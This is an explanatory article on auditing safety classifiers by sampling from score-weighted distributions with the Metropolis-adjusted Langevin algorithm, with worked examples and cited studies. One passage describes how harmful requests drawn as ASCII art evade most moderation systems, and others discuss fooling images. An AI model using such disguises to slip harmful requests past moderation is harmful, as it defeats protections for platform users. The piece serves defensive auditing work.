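# Auditing a safety classifier by sampling the inputs it treats as typical of a harmful category

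## What a classifier treats as typical, and why an auditor would sample it

A safety classifier is a model that scores text or images for harmful categories such as hate, violence or self-harm, so that a website or chatbot operator can flag or block whatever scores too high. An audit is an organised search for the classifier's mistakes. Most audits either run the classifier on a prepared set of labelled examples or search for an input that fools it. An auditor can instead build a probability distribution that favours inputs the classifier assigns strongly to a category, draw some at random, and look at them. If the draws for "hate" keep turning out to be harmless remarks about chess, the classifier is mistaking those remarks for hate.

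An auditor can draw the samples with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a random walk that follows the classifier's gradients, the directions in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. Nobody appears to have published this exact kind of audit on a deployed safety classifier, so the evidence for the method comes from smaller and simpler models.

### What the classifier outputs

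OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free moderation model it offers developers, gives the full result for one frame of a war film. The model returns thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one per category. Violence gets 0.86, graphic violence 0.38, and hate less than one millionth. The model also returns yes-or-no flags, and only the violence flag is set for this frame.

A score of this kind is usually calculated from a logit, a raw number that can be any size, positive or negative. If the categories exclude one another, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the categories can overlap, as violence and graphic violence do, designers commonly convert each logit separately with the logistic function. A logit of 0 then becomes 0.5, 1.8 becomes 0.86,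 and −0.5 becomes 0.38.

In the last step, the system flags any input that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not expose its thresholds. An outsider therefore sees only the scores and the flags.

Many newer safety classifiers are language models that write their verdict in words. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes Meta's Llama Guard 3 as generating a judgment that a message is safe or unsafe and naming the categories that an unsafe message violates. Such a classifier still computes a logit for every word it might write next, so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a numerical score.

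### False alarms and missed harms

A classifier can make a mistake by flagging something harmless or meaningless (a false alarm) or passing something harmful (a missed harm). A single mistake may be an accident, but a blind spot is a kind of input that the classifier systematically gets wrong.

Hate speech classifiers can mistake talk about chess for hate speech. In June 2020 YouTube blocked the channel of the chess commentator Antonio Radić for "harmful and dangerous" content, then restored it within a day. YouTube never explained the block, but Radić suspected the phrase "black against white". To follow up, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, ran two hate speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. The classifier trained on Twitter posts flagged 1.25% of the comments, and the one trained on a white supremacist forum flagged 0.43%. When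 the researchers read 1,000 of the flagged comments, 82.4% were false alarms, including "White's attack on Black is brutal". They think words like *black*, *white*, *attack* and *threat* caused the false alarms, though they did not test this by changing the words. Since about 99% of the comments passed, the classifiers presumably misread only some narrower way of talking about chess.

A classifier can miss a harmful request when its words are drawn as ASCII art, for example "how to shoplift", which OpenAI gives as an example of illicit content, in huge letters made of slashes and underscores. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 moderation systems, including general-purpose language models prompted to act as moderators. The best systems caught about 93 to 95% of plainly worded harmful requests. When requests were disguised as ASCII art, the median system caught 11.6%,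 and 17 of the 19 systems in that test caught fewer than half. The two detectors that did catch ASCII art also wrongly flagged most of the harmless ASCII art.

Developers can act on a blind spot once they know which pattern of inputs causes it. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that its models may be biased towards certain demographic attributes. To counter this, the company generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling in either a demographic group, which makes the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which makes it safe. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where the score combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. But the company could write the templates only after someone had guessed the pattern. In the chess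 case, the clue was a blocked channel. The main attraction of letting the classifier generate the examples is that an auditor might find such patterns without waiting for an incident.

### Why "typical" needs a prior

Most classifiers do not store what a typical member of a category looks like, so an auditor usually can't read a typical hateful comment directly out of a hate classifier. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of classifier. A discriminative classifier, which is what most people mean by a classifier, learns p(y | x), the probability of a category *y* given an input *x*. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of an input given the category, so it has to model everything about the input, including how often it occurs.

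Suppose a softmax classifier has two categories, harmful and safe. Logits of 2 and 0 give a harmful probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 102 and 100. Adding the same amount to both logits never changes the probabilities, even if that amount is different for every input. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used this freedom to train networks so that the overall size of the logits also tracked how probable an image was. Ordinary training doesn't require this, so a large logit from an ordinary classifier is no evidence that the input is common, or even that it would ever occur.

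A discriminatively trained classifier can also rely on only a few features. Li and colleagues explain that once a superficial feature gives the right answer on most training examples, the error on those examples flattens out and further training does little to teach the classifier anything deeper. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, their discriminative classifier was right 90.6% of the time on data like its training data but only 53.3% of the time on its worst subgroup of comments. A generative classifier scored lower on data like its training data (79.8%) but higher on its worst subgroup (61.4%). An auditor's sample may therefore contain the few features the classifier responds to and hardly anything else that a person would associate with the category.

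Sampling inputs from a discriminative classifier requires a prior, which specifies how plausible each input is before considering the classifier's output. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an input given the category is proportional to the input's prior probability times the probability the classifier assigns to the category given that input. This is the target distribution, which the sampler is designed to draw from.

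The prior can matter more than the classifier. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 chess comments that a classifier scores at 0.6 for hate, and 10 abusive comments that it scores at 0.99. Multiplying the number of comments by their score gives the chess comments a total weight of 6,000 and the abusive ones 9.9, so more than 99% of draws will be about chess. On another forum, where abuse is common and nobody discusses chess, the same classifier would treat abuse as typical of hate.

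Unless the auditor deliberately chooses a prior, it is often flat, meaning that every possible grid of pixels is equally plausible. Almost all of these grids look like television static. If the classifier gives static even a modest score for violence, static may well be its typical violent image. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) split their target into a prior and a classifier in the same way. They warn that without a good prior the search may find "fooling" examples, which are images that the classifier scores highly but nobody can recognise. Whether to exclude static from an audit or count it as a finding depends on what the auditor wants to know.

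### The highest-scoring input is not a typical one

In the forum example, the top-scoring comment was abusive and the typical one was about chess. When inputs consist of many numbers, as images do, the gap between a distribution's peak and the region containing most of its probability becomes very large, even for simple distributions.

Suppose a point has 1,000 coordinates, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The probability density is highest at the origin, where every coordinate is zero. The squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares, each averaging 1, so it averages 1,000, and the distance is about √1,000, or 31.6. *SunBURST* (2026) gives the spread of this distance as roughly 0.7 whatever the number of dimensions, so a draw closer than 29 or farther than 34 would be rare, and one near the origin will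 never happen in practice.

This holds even though the density at the origin is about 10^217 times the density at radius 31.6. Density is probability per unit of volume, and there is almost no volume near the origin. The volume of a thin shell grows with the 999th power of its radius, which is enough to offset the lower density. A tutorial from Stan, a statistical software project, gives a version with coin flips. Suppose you flip a coin 100 times, and it lands heads with probability 0.8. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about a trillion times more probable than any particular sequence with 80 heads and 20 tails. But there are about 5 × 10^20 sequences with 80 heads, so you will see close to 80 heads, not 100.

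The same effect makes it hard to find an average person. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) describes a US Air Force study that measured 4,063 men on ten bodily dimensions and found none who was near the average on all ten. Even a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 dimensions.

In sampling, a typical input is one from the region that holds most of the target distribution's probability, which need not include the point of highest density. The distinction matters to an auditor because optimisation and sampling can both use the gradient but return different inputs. Optimisation moves uphill until it reaches a peak. On the Gaussian, it ends at the origin from every starting point, which sampling would almost never produce. A sampler returns a different point from the shell each time.

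Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar with a real image classifier. Their earlier method used optimisation to find images that strongly activated the classifier's output for a category. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept producing close-ups of a plant against a green background, even from different random starts. Those images resembled the nine training photographs that activated the output most, but cardoon photographs in general were much more varied. Adding a better prior and a little random noise gave images closer to the real variety. Their procedure only approximates sampling, and the images were compared by eye, but the results show two problems with using optimisation for an audit, which are that it finds extreme inputs and that it may find the same extreme repeatedly.

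The figure of 31.6 is specific to the Gaussian and will not hold for a classifier. A real target may have many peaks with little or no probability between them, so an optimiser may stop at a different peak on each run and a sampler may get stuck near one. In both cases, the height of a peak is a poor guide to how much probability surrounds it, and finding more peaks would not show an auditor how much of the probability lies on a given kind of input. Samples can show this if the sampler has worked properly. If a third of them are chess remarks, then about a third of the target's probability lies on chess remarks.

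### Drawing the samples

Drawing directly from such a target is infeasible because it would require adding up the weights of all possible inputs. With 256 shades of grey, there are around 10^1888 possible images the size of that handwritten digit. Markov chain sampling instead starts at some input and repeatedly makes a random change to get the next one, with each step depending only on the current input. Given suitable rules for moving, the share of time the sampler spends in any region approaches that region's share of the probability. The rules need only the ratio between the weights of two inputs, so the sampler never has to compute the total.

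Most purely random changes are wasted when there are hundreds of directions to choose from. Langevin dynamics improves on them by taking a small step along the gradient and then adding random noise. The gradient moves the walk towards probable inputs, and the noise keeps it from settling on a peak. MALA adds a test that accepts or rejects each step, to correct for the errors that steps of finite size introduce. Both methods need the classifier's gradients, which a public service that returns only scores does not supply.

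The idea of turning a trained classifier into a sampler in this way goes back to Nobandegani and Shultz (2017), in *Converting Cascade-Correlation Neural Nets into Probabilistic Generative Models*. Their interest was psychological, because people can imagine an elephant as well as recognise one, even an elephant with green stripes, whereas the networks psychologists used to model learning could only recognise. They built a target distribution from the network's output, giving more weight to inputs whose output was closer to the desired category, and sampled from it with MALA. The audit builds on their passing remark that the samples could serve "to diagnose what the network knows" during training, particularly for inputs with many dimensions.

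Instead of such inputs, they used pairs of numbers, so that the results would fit on a plot. In one test the category occupied two opposite quarters of a square. With good settings, virtually all of the 2,000 samples fell in the right areas and covered them almost evenly, but with a step size a hundred times smaller the chain moved very slowly. The other test used two interlocking spirals and 15,000 samples. These runs show that the sampler can recover what a small network has learned. They are weak evidence that it helps with diagnosis, because with two inputs one can plot the network's output directly, and there is little gap between the distribution's peak and the bulk of its probability. Nguyen and colleagues had posted their image work, on far larger networks, about a month earlier, but they wanted realistic pictures and left out the accept-or-reject test.

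A sequel, *Example Generation Under Constraints Using Cascade Correlation Neural Nets* (Nobandegani and Shultz, 2018), added two things an auditor needs. It noted that the method applies to any deterministic discriminative network, and it showed how to write constraints on the inputs into the target as a prior. Its tests again used two inputs.

The auditor first chooses a category, a prior, and how strongly to favour high scores. The auditor then runs the sampler, preferably several times from different starting points, and checks whether the runs agree, because a chain that stays near its starting point can give a false picture that looks reliable. Many of the samples may look like noise, but the auditor reads them for anything they have in common and forms a hypothesis, for example that the classifier treats colour words next to verbs of combat as hate. To test it, the auditor writes new,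 ordinary sentences, half like "the black bishop attacks the white king" and half with the colours removed, and runs the classifier on both. If removing the colours makes no difference to what gets flagged, the hypothesis was wrong and the auditor needs to reread the samples.

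## Choosing the distribution to sample from

The target distribution determines what an auditor can learn from the samples. An auditor can run the same sampler on the same classifier and get chess remarks from one target and static from another, and both sets can be correct draws from their targets.

### A prior multiplied by a score

For an input *x* and a category *y*, Bayes' rule is

p(x | y) = p(x) × p(y | x) / p(y)

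The divisor p(y) is the same for every input, so it cancels when the sampler compares two inputs, leaving the prior p(x) multiplied by the classifier's probability p(y | x). The logarithm of this product is a sum, so the gradient that steers the sampler is also a sum, with one term from the prior and one from the classifier.

The auditor can add a number called the inverse temperature, β (beta), which sets how strongly the target favours inputs with high scores:

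target(x) is proportional to p(x) × exp(β × score(x))

If the score is log p(y | x), β = 1 gives the posterior p(x | y) by Bayes' rule, and β = 0 gives the prior. As β grows, the target concentrates on the highest-scoring inputs, so sampling approaches optimisation.

In the forum example, 10,000 chess comments score 0.6 and 10 abusive ones score 0.99. Chess comments make up 99% of the draws at β = 1, 87% at β = 10, and 4% at β = 20. The forum and the classifier are the same in all three cases, so if the system flags everything above 0.5, it still flags all 10,000 chess comments even when they are almost absent from the sample. A high β is fine for finding out what the classifier scores highest, but it makes mistakes with middling scores hard to find.

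The auditor also has to choose the score and the prior. The table lists the main options, where *P* is the classifier's probability for the category and *z* is the corresponding logit.

| Target | Weight of an input | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, flat prior | exp(−β × squared distance from an ideal output) | Which inputs give an output close to the one I specified? |
| Probability, flat prior | P^β | Of all possible inputs, what do the ones with a high probability look like? |
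| Logit | exp(βz) | What is typical of the category if the logits also measure how common an input is? |
| Explicit prior | p(x) × P^β | Of inputs I consider plausible, which does the classifier assign to the category? |

### Scores that need only the classifier

Nobandegani and Shultz used the squared distance between the network's output and the ideal output for the category. Their networks' outputs range from −0.5 to +0.5, and the ideal is +0.5 for the chosen category and −0.5 for every other. With a single output, the squared distance is at most 1, so the best possible input gets e^β times the weight of the worst. This factor is about 2.7 at β = 1, which was too weak in their simulations, and about 22,000 at β = 10, which worked.

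Nobandegani and Shultz call this target p(X | Y), but the formula has no term for how plausible an input is, so it assumes a flat prior. One advantage is that the auditor can replace the ideal output with any other, though they did not try this. For example, sampling for high violence and low hate would show what separates the two categories, and sampling for an output at the flagging threshold would produce borderline inputs.

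Squared distance hardly changes while the classifier firmly rejects an input. If the score rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its squared distance from a perfect score of 1 falls only from 0.999998 to 0.998, but its logarithm rises by 6.9. Squared distance therefore gives almost no direction to a chain that starts on a firmly rejected input. Nguyen and colleagues note that the gradient of the softmax probability similarly vanishes as the probability approaches zero. They suggest that this may be why earlier researchers got poor images from it and preferred to follow the gradient of the logit. The gradient of the log-probability doesn't vanish this way, and it is the one that follows from Bayes' rule.

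Following the logit brings in a prior that the auditor did not choose. Grathwohl and colleagues interpret exp(logit), divided by a constant, as the joint probability of an input and a category. Adding this up over all the categories gives the probability of the input itself:

p(x) is proportional to exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)

Dividing the joint probability by p(x) gives the ordinary softmax. So an auditor who samples in proportion to exp(logit) is sampling in proportion to the softmax probability multiplied by the sum of exp(logit) over all categories, which acts as an implicit prior over inputs. Under this prior, an input with logits of 102 and 100 is e^100 (about 10^43) times as likely as one with logits of 2 and 0, although the classifier gives both the same probabilities.

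*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that this prior may have little to do with the classifier's decisions. Adding the same function of the input to every logit does not change the probabilities, but it can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily. It does not affect the gradient of the log-probability, which is the gradient of the category's logit minus a probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients, so any term common to all of them cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that tools based on logit gradients describe the implicit density and not the decision rule, and they advise against using such tools to interpret a classifier.

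Srinivas and Fleuret examined the implicit prior of an ordinary image network, a ResNet-18 trained to 78% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They compared exp(logit) for the photographs before and after adding random noise. The noisy versions had higher density on average, so under this target they count as more typical than the originals.

The logits still carried some information about the categories. When Srinivas and Fleuret started from random images and used gradient ascent to raise a category's logit, a separately trained network assigned 59% of the resulting images to that category, although none looked realistic. Training ResNet-18 with a penalty on large gradients raised this to 80% but lowered its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The researchers think ordinary training may partly align the implicit density with real data by accident, but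 they could not explain why it would.

Grathwohl and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to have this alignment. In one test, they started from noise and changed the image until the probability of "car" passed 0.9. An ordinary classifier reached that level on unstructured noise, but with theirs the image developed recognisable features of cars. Its implicit prior still favoured certain kinds of image. When they ranked all their generated images by density, the top 100 were all cars, and within each category the densest images had a white background and a centred object. The classifier was also less accurate, scoring 92.9% on ten categories of photographs against 95.8% for a standard network. An auditor can't use this remedy because retraining would produce a different classifier from the one being audited.

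Many safety classifiers give each category its own logistic output because the categories overlap. The probability then determines the logit, so there is no common shift to account for, and exp(logit) equals the odds, P/(1 − P). The logit target therefore gives an input scored at 0.9999 about ten times the weight of one scored at 0.999, while the probability target weights them almost equally. With a flat prior, the logit target suits an auditor who wants to see extreme scores, and the probability target suits one who cares about anything the system would flag.

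### A flat prior needs a bounded input space

If inputs can be arbitrarily large, a flat prior usually leaves no distribution to sample from. Suppose the input is a single number *x* and the classifier's probability is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x). The probabilities at *x* and −*x* add to 1, so the area under the curve between −A and A is A. This area grows without limit as A increases, so no constant can scale the total to 1.

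A chain on this target drifts away. To the left of zero, the gradient of the log-probability is close to 1 and pushes the chain to the right. To the right of zero, the gradient fades and the chain moves mostly by random noise. If the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 1, the chain will typically be around 100 after 10,000 steps and around 1,000 after a million. The accept-or-reject test does not stop the drift, because neighbouring points have nearly equal weights. On exp(logit), which here is e^x, the gradient never fades, so the chain moves to the right at a steady speed.

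Real networks can behave in the same way. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition, a ReLU network's confidence in some category approaches 1 as almost any input is scaled up. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. An input that is scaled up far enough enters a region that it never leaves, where the category whose logit rises fastest ends up with nearly all the probability.

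Low confidence far from the training data would not solve the problem. Hein and colleagues prove that another kind of network, the radial basis function network, spreads its probability almost evenly over the categories when an input is far from all its training examples. But a constant probability over an infinite volume still adds up to infinity. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes an extra category that dominates the original ones far from the data, but this again changes the classifier.

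Image pixels are bounded between black and white, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. Nobandegani and Shultz's training points were also bounded, since they lay inside squares. Where the inputs have no natural limits, the auditor needs to impose some or use a prior that falls off with distance. With a standard Gaussian prior, the total area in the one-number example is one half, so the distribution exists and a chain can converge to it.

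### Counting the noise

Bounds make the flat prior usable, but nearly every image within them is random noise. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, estimated how many of all possible images receive each logit value from networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They used Wang–Landau sampling, a method from physics that steers a chain towards the logit values it has visited least. They chose which pixel changes to propose using the classifier's gradient.

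The researchers first checked the method on images so small that they could try every one. A 5-by-5 image in pure black and white has 2^25 possible versions, about 34 million. They ran all of them through a small convolutional network with a test accuracy of 99.7% and counted how often each logit occurred. The sampler's histogram matched the exact one almost perfectly. The most common logit was about −5, and the peak was broad enough to cover nearly the whole range of outputs. They had expected a peak at zero, which would mean that the network did not favor either class for most meaningless images.

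The researchers then used 28-by-28 greyscale images with 256 possible values per pixel. A simple convolutional network scored 97.8% on the test set. Positive logits meant "1" and negative logits meant "0", and the test images had logits between −20 and 12. The vast majority of possible images look like static and had logits near −55, so the network classified them as "0" more confidently than any real zero. The number of images fell steadily as the logit rose from −55 to 18. The researchers conjecture that the network classified static as "0" because static is slightly closer to zeros than to ones. Its average pixel-by-pixel distance was 0.312 from zeros and 0.324 from ones, which is weak evidence at best.

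Next they grouped the logits into bands five units wide and looked at 200 images from each, with 50,000 pixel changes between one draw and the next. They saw no recognisable digit among the hundreds of images, even though many had the same logits as real digits. But more of the images had a black background as the logit rose, so they suggest that the network may rely heavily on the background. They did not test this hypothesis by changing the backgrounds of real digits, but it is the kind an auditor hopes to get from samples that look like noise.

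Using the gradient made the sampler much faster. With random pixel changes, ordinary Wang–Landau sampling took 60 million steps, or about ten days, to move from a logit of −55 to −53. The gradient version covered the range from −55 to 18 within two iterations, each of which runs until the sampler has visited all the logit values roughly equally.

Liu and colleagues also tried a ResNet-18 that classified every test image correctly. Its logits for unrecognisable images ran from about −220 to −33, and the sampler found a steep drop in the number of images at the upper end. The researchers sampled logits from −30 to 20 separately and saw pixel patterns similar to the first network's, with broader noisy borders. But the sampler had not converged, and they draw no conclusions about how this network's logits are distributed.

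They also note that they have no proof that their combination of two methods converges, that people had to inspect the images by hand, and that the results apply only to these trained networks. A different starting point or training set could give a different histogram. Still, the study establishes that a network can do very well on its test set while giving extreme scores to almost every possible image.

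### How large β has to be

The histogram also lets us estimate how large β must be under a flat prior. The calculation below uses Liu and colleagues' numbers, but they did not do this calculation.

They estimate that images with a logit of −20 are e^2000 times rarer than those near −55, and that images with a logit of 18 are e^5500 times rarer. These ratios are easier to compare by their exponents, measured in nats, where one nat is a factor of *e*. Suppose an auditor wants typical examples of "1" and samples images with weight exp(βz), where z is the logit and β = 1. Moving from a logit of −55 to 18 raises an image's weight by 73 nats, but images at 18 are rarer by 5,500 nats. Even a perfect sampler would therefore almost always return images near −55, which are static that the network classifies as "0" with near certainty.

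For the weighting to offset the fall in the number of images, β would have to be about 5,500/73, or 75. That is only an average, because the number of images falls faster at higher logits. It falls by about 57 nats per unit of logit between −55 and −20, and by about 92 between −20 and 18. On these figures, the typical image would have a logit near −55 if β were well below 57, and near 18 if β were well above 92.

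The estimate of e^5500 must be too high, however, because there are only about 10^1888, or e^4348, possible images of this size. No logit that occurs can be more than e^4348 times rarer than another. This limit of 4,348 nats lowers the average to at most 60. For this network, β would probably need to be in the tens, and certainly not 1.

If the auditor uses the probability instead of the logit, β has to be larger still. The log-probability levels off as the probability P approaches 1, because it rises only 1 − P times as fast as the logit. If images become rarer by 60 nats per unit of the logit, β has to be 120 to keep the typical image at a probability of 0.5, and 6,000 to keep it at 0.99.

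Squared distance does worst. With one output and β = 10, the setting that worked for Nobandegani and Shultz, it can favour one input over another by at most 10 nats. That was enough in their two-quarters test, where the category covered half the square and the sampler only had to overcome odds of one to one. It makes no practical difference against thousands of nats. Raising β into the thousands might compensate in theory, but a chain that began in static would still have almost no gradient to follow.

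Image samplers often run at a very high implicit β. In a correct Langevin step, the multiplier on the gradient is half the variance of the noise. Grathwohl and colleagues used a multiplier of 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. Half the variance is 0.00005, so their multiplier is 20,000 times too large for β = 1, which is roughly the same as sampling at β = 20,000. They explain that the noise overwhelms the gradient at the correct ratio, and they acknowledge that theirs is no longer a valid sampler. This may not matter for making pictures, but an auditor who copies these settings will get samples from close to the peaks of the distribution.

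### Supplying a realistic prior

Raising β leads the sampler to images with higher scores, but they may look just as much like noise. Liu and colleagues found no digits in their highest band either. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from a chosen category to images that produce it, adding random changes that leave each linear layer's output unchanged. In all cases, they obtained random-looking images with near-perfect scores. An auditor who wants images that resemble real ones needs a prior that gives such images higher probability.

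Nguyen and colleagues wrote the sampler's step so that the prior and the classifier appear separately, where ∇ stands for the gradient:

next x = x + ε₁ × ∇log p(x) + ε₂ × ∇log p(y | x) + noise with standard deviation ε₃

The ε₁ term moves the image towards a generic realistic picture, the ε₂ term towards higher confidence in the chosen category, and the noise makes the chain explore. One can see what each does by setting it to zero:

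- With ε₁ = 0, the prior is flat. Earlier methods that produced fooling images had this form.
- With ε₂ = 0, the classifier has no influence, and the sampler produces realistic images of any category.
- With ε₃ = 0, the procedure is optimisation.

Some earlier work tried to avoid fooling images by shrinking the image slightly towards the average at every step. In this scheme, that amounts to using a Gaussian prior and adding no noise. Other researchers blurred or shifted the image, which also crudely encodes what pictures look like.

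Nguyen and colleagues instead learned the prior from data. One version used a denoiser, a network trained to remove random noise from images. If R(x) is the cleaned-up image and σ the standard deviation of the noise used in training, then

∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

Cleaning an image moves it towards the region where real images are common, so the correction points in the direction of increasing p(x). The approximation becomes exact for a perfectly trained denoiser as σ approaches zero. But the denoiser gives only the gradient, and MALA's accept-or-reject test needs the ratio of p(x) between two images. Nguyen and colleagues skip the test. An auditor who wants to keep it needs a prior that gives p(x) itself. A language model can do this for text, because the log-probabilities of successive words add up to log p(x).

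The denoiser on its own modelled real images poorly, and the chain moved slowly from one picture to the next. Adding a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image, improved the results. The sampler then changes the code instead of the pixels, and the classifier scores the resulting image. The earlier method that kept producing the same close-up of a thistle used a generator with a simple Gaussian prior on the codes. The version that produced varied images combined the generator with a learned prior on the codes.

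That version had hardly any randomness, with ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10^−17. By the same arithmetic, this corresponds to a β of about 2 × 10^34. For one display, the researchers also discarded every image with a probability below 0.97. Their results show that a learned prior gives recognisable and varied images, but an auditor could not treat the proportions of each kind of image as the classifier's own.

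The generator also limits what an audit can find. When the researchers swapped in a classifier for 205 kinds of scene, such as hotel rooms and alleys, the generator produced realistic examples although it had not been trained on those categories. It did much worse with people and giraffes, which were also not categories in its training set, and it still produced some fooling images when they replaced the classifier with a captioning network. The poor results with people would be a serious problem in auditing a classifier of violence or hate, since most of the relevant pictures contain people. The auditor would see distorted figures without knowing whether the distortion came from the classifier or the generator.

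One demonstration by Nguyen and colleagues comes close to what an auditor wants. They took a single unit inside an image classifier that earlier researchers had identified as a face detector, and generated images that activated it. Many showed human faces, but others showed dogs' faces, the windows of a house, or something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch, which nobody had to think of in advance. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2016 project by G. Goh that attached their earlier generator to Yahoo's open-source classifier for sexually explicit images. This is the nearest precedent involving a safety classifier, but that generator method used optimisation, not sampling.

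*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2024 paper on verifying classifiers, rejects the uniform distribution because the errors found by sampling from it may not be meaningful inputs. It calls instead for a distribution that concentrates on inputs people find meaningful, mostly avoids cases on the true boundary between categories, and is quick to sample from. The first and third criteria suit an audit well. The second is more doubtful, because borderline cases are often the ones a moderation team argues about. An auditor who excludes them gets clearer errors but doesn't learn how the classifier handles them.

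The right prior depends on whose inputs the auditor cares about. A forum operator worried about false alarms could use a language model trained on the forum's own posts. An auditor concerned with missed harm has to restrict the prior to content already known to be harmful. A flat or nearly flat prior makes sense when an attacker can submit anything, including static.

A realistic prior also makes β much less of a problem, because it removes most of the noise that a high β was needed to overcome. The Twitter-trained classifier in the chess study flagged 1.25% of comments. Suppose it gave each flagged comment a score of 0.9 and every other comment 0.01. If the prior is the collection of comments, 53% of draws are flagged comments at β = 1 and 99% at β = 2. The auditor can start at β = 1, where Bayes' rule holds and the proportions can be read literally, and raise β only if too few of the draws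 are flagged.

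## Running the sampler on images and on text

Once the auditor has chosen a target, MALA needs only the target's value and gradient at each input, plus random numbers. It suits images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Words are discrete, so samplers for text have to choose among whole words instead of taking a small step.

### One step of MALA

Let π(x) be the target's weight at an input *x*, before scaling the weights to add up to 1. Let g(x) be the gradient of log π(x), and let τ (tau) be the step size. From the current input *x*, one step goes as follows:

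1. Propose a new input, x* = x + τ g(x) + noise. The noise is a separate Gaussian draw for each coordinate, with mean 0 and variance 2τ.
2. Calculate the acceptance ratio, r = [π(x*) / π(x)] × [q(x | x*) / q(x* | x)].
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below r, move to x*. Otherwise stay at x and record x again.

Here q(b | a) is the probability density of proposing *b* from *a*. Because the noise is Gaussian, q(b | a) is proportional to exp(−‖b − a − τ g(a)‖² / 4τ), where ‖ ‖ means ordinary distance.

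The first factor of r raises the chance of accepting inputs with more weight. The second corrects for the gradient, which makes an uphill move more likely to be proposed than the downhill move that would undo it. With both factors, a chain that already follows the target moves from x to x* exactly as often as from x* to x, so it keeps following the target. An auditor who discards the repeats in step 3 will undercount the inputs that the chain rarely leaves.

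A step does not depend on the normalising constant Z, the total of the weights over all possible inputs. Z cancels in the ratio π(x*)/π(x), and log Z is a constant, so it contributes nothing to the gradient.

The gradient is taken with respect to the input, so it measures how the classifier's score changes with each pixel. Backpropagation computes it the same way as in training, when the examples are held fixed and the gradient measures how the error changes with each of the network's weights. The weights stay fixed during an audit, so sampling does not change the classifier.

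### Two steps by hand

Take a single number *x* as the input, a standard Gaussian as the prior, and a classifier whose probability is the logistic function of 4x. With β = 1, the target is

π(x) = exp(−x²/2) / (1 + e^(−4x))

and its log-gradient is g(x) = 4(1 − P(x)) − x, where P(x) is the classifier's probability. Suppose the chain is at x = 0 and τ = 0.1. The gradient there is 2, so proposals centre on 0.2, with a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. The table works through two possible proposals.

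| Quantity | x* = 0.5 | x* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise needed to get there | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| π(x*) / π(0) | 1.555 | 0.648 |
| Gradient at x* | −0.023 | −1.490 |
| Centre of proposals from x* | 0.498 | 1.351 |
| q(0 given x*) / q(x* given 0) | 0.674 | 0.713 |
| Acceptance ratio r | 1.05 | 0.46 |

The target has 55% more weight at 0.5 than at 0. But the gradient makes the chain more likely to propose the move from 0 to 0.5 and barely raises the chance of proposing the reverse move, so the second factor cuts the ratio to 1.05. The chain always accepts the move because the ratio is still above 1.

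At 1.5 the classifier's probability is close to 1, but the input is less plausible than 0 under the prior. The ratio is 0.46, so the chain accepts this proposal 46% of the time and otherwise records 0 again. About one in 550 proposals from 0 is 1.5 or more.

In this example one can find Z, which is about 1.25. Dividing every weight by 1.25 would leave both acceptance ratios unchanged.

### The two-dimensional simulations

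Nobandegani and Shultz ran these steps on cascade-correlation networks, which add hidden units one at a time as training requires. For the two-quarters task, a continuous version of XOR, they trained a network on a grid of 100 points spaced 0.1 apart. The trained network had six hidden layers.

They generated 2,000 samples at each setting. With τ = 0.005, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the grid spacing. A random walk of 2,000 such steps typically covers about 4.5 units, several times the width of the square, so the chain has time to explore. With τ = 0.00005, the same number of steps covers about 0.45 units, less than half the square's width, which explains the very slow movement they saw. With the weak setting of β = 1, the chain explored well but left many samples in the wrong quarters. With β = 10 and the opposite category as the target, the chain accepted 65% of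 its proposals.

The two-spirals task had 194 training points, 97 per spiral, in a square 13 units wide. The trained network had 14 hidden layers. With β = 20 and τ = 0.7, a run of 15,000 samples accepted 40.7% of proposals for one spiral and 40.3% for the other. A step size has to be judged relative to the scale of the inputs. By that measure, the noise is almost the same in both tasks, at 9% and 10%, even though this τ is much larger than 0.005.

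Nobandegani and Shultz kept every sample, including those from the start of each run, when the chain may not yet have reached the target. They argue that discarding early samples is less necessary because the gradient moves the chain to the right region quickly. This is plausible on a small square, where no starting point is far from the category.

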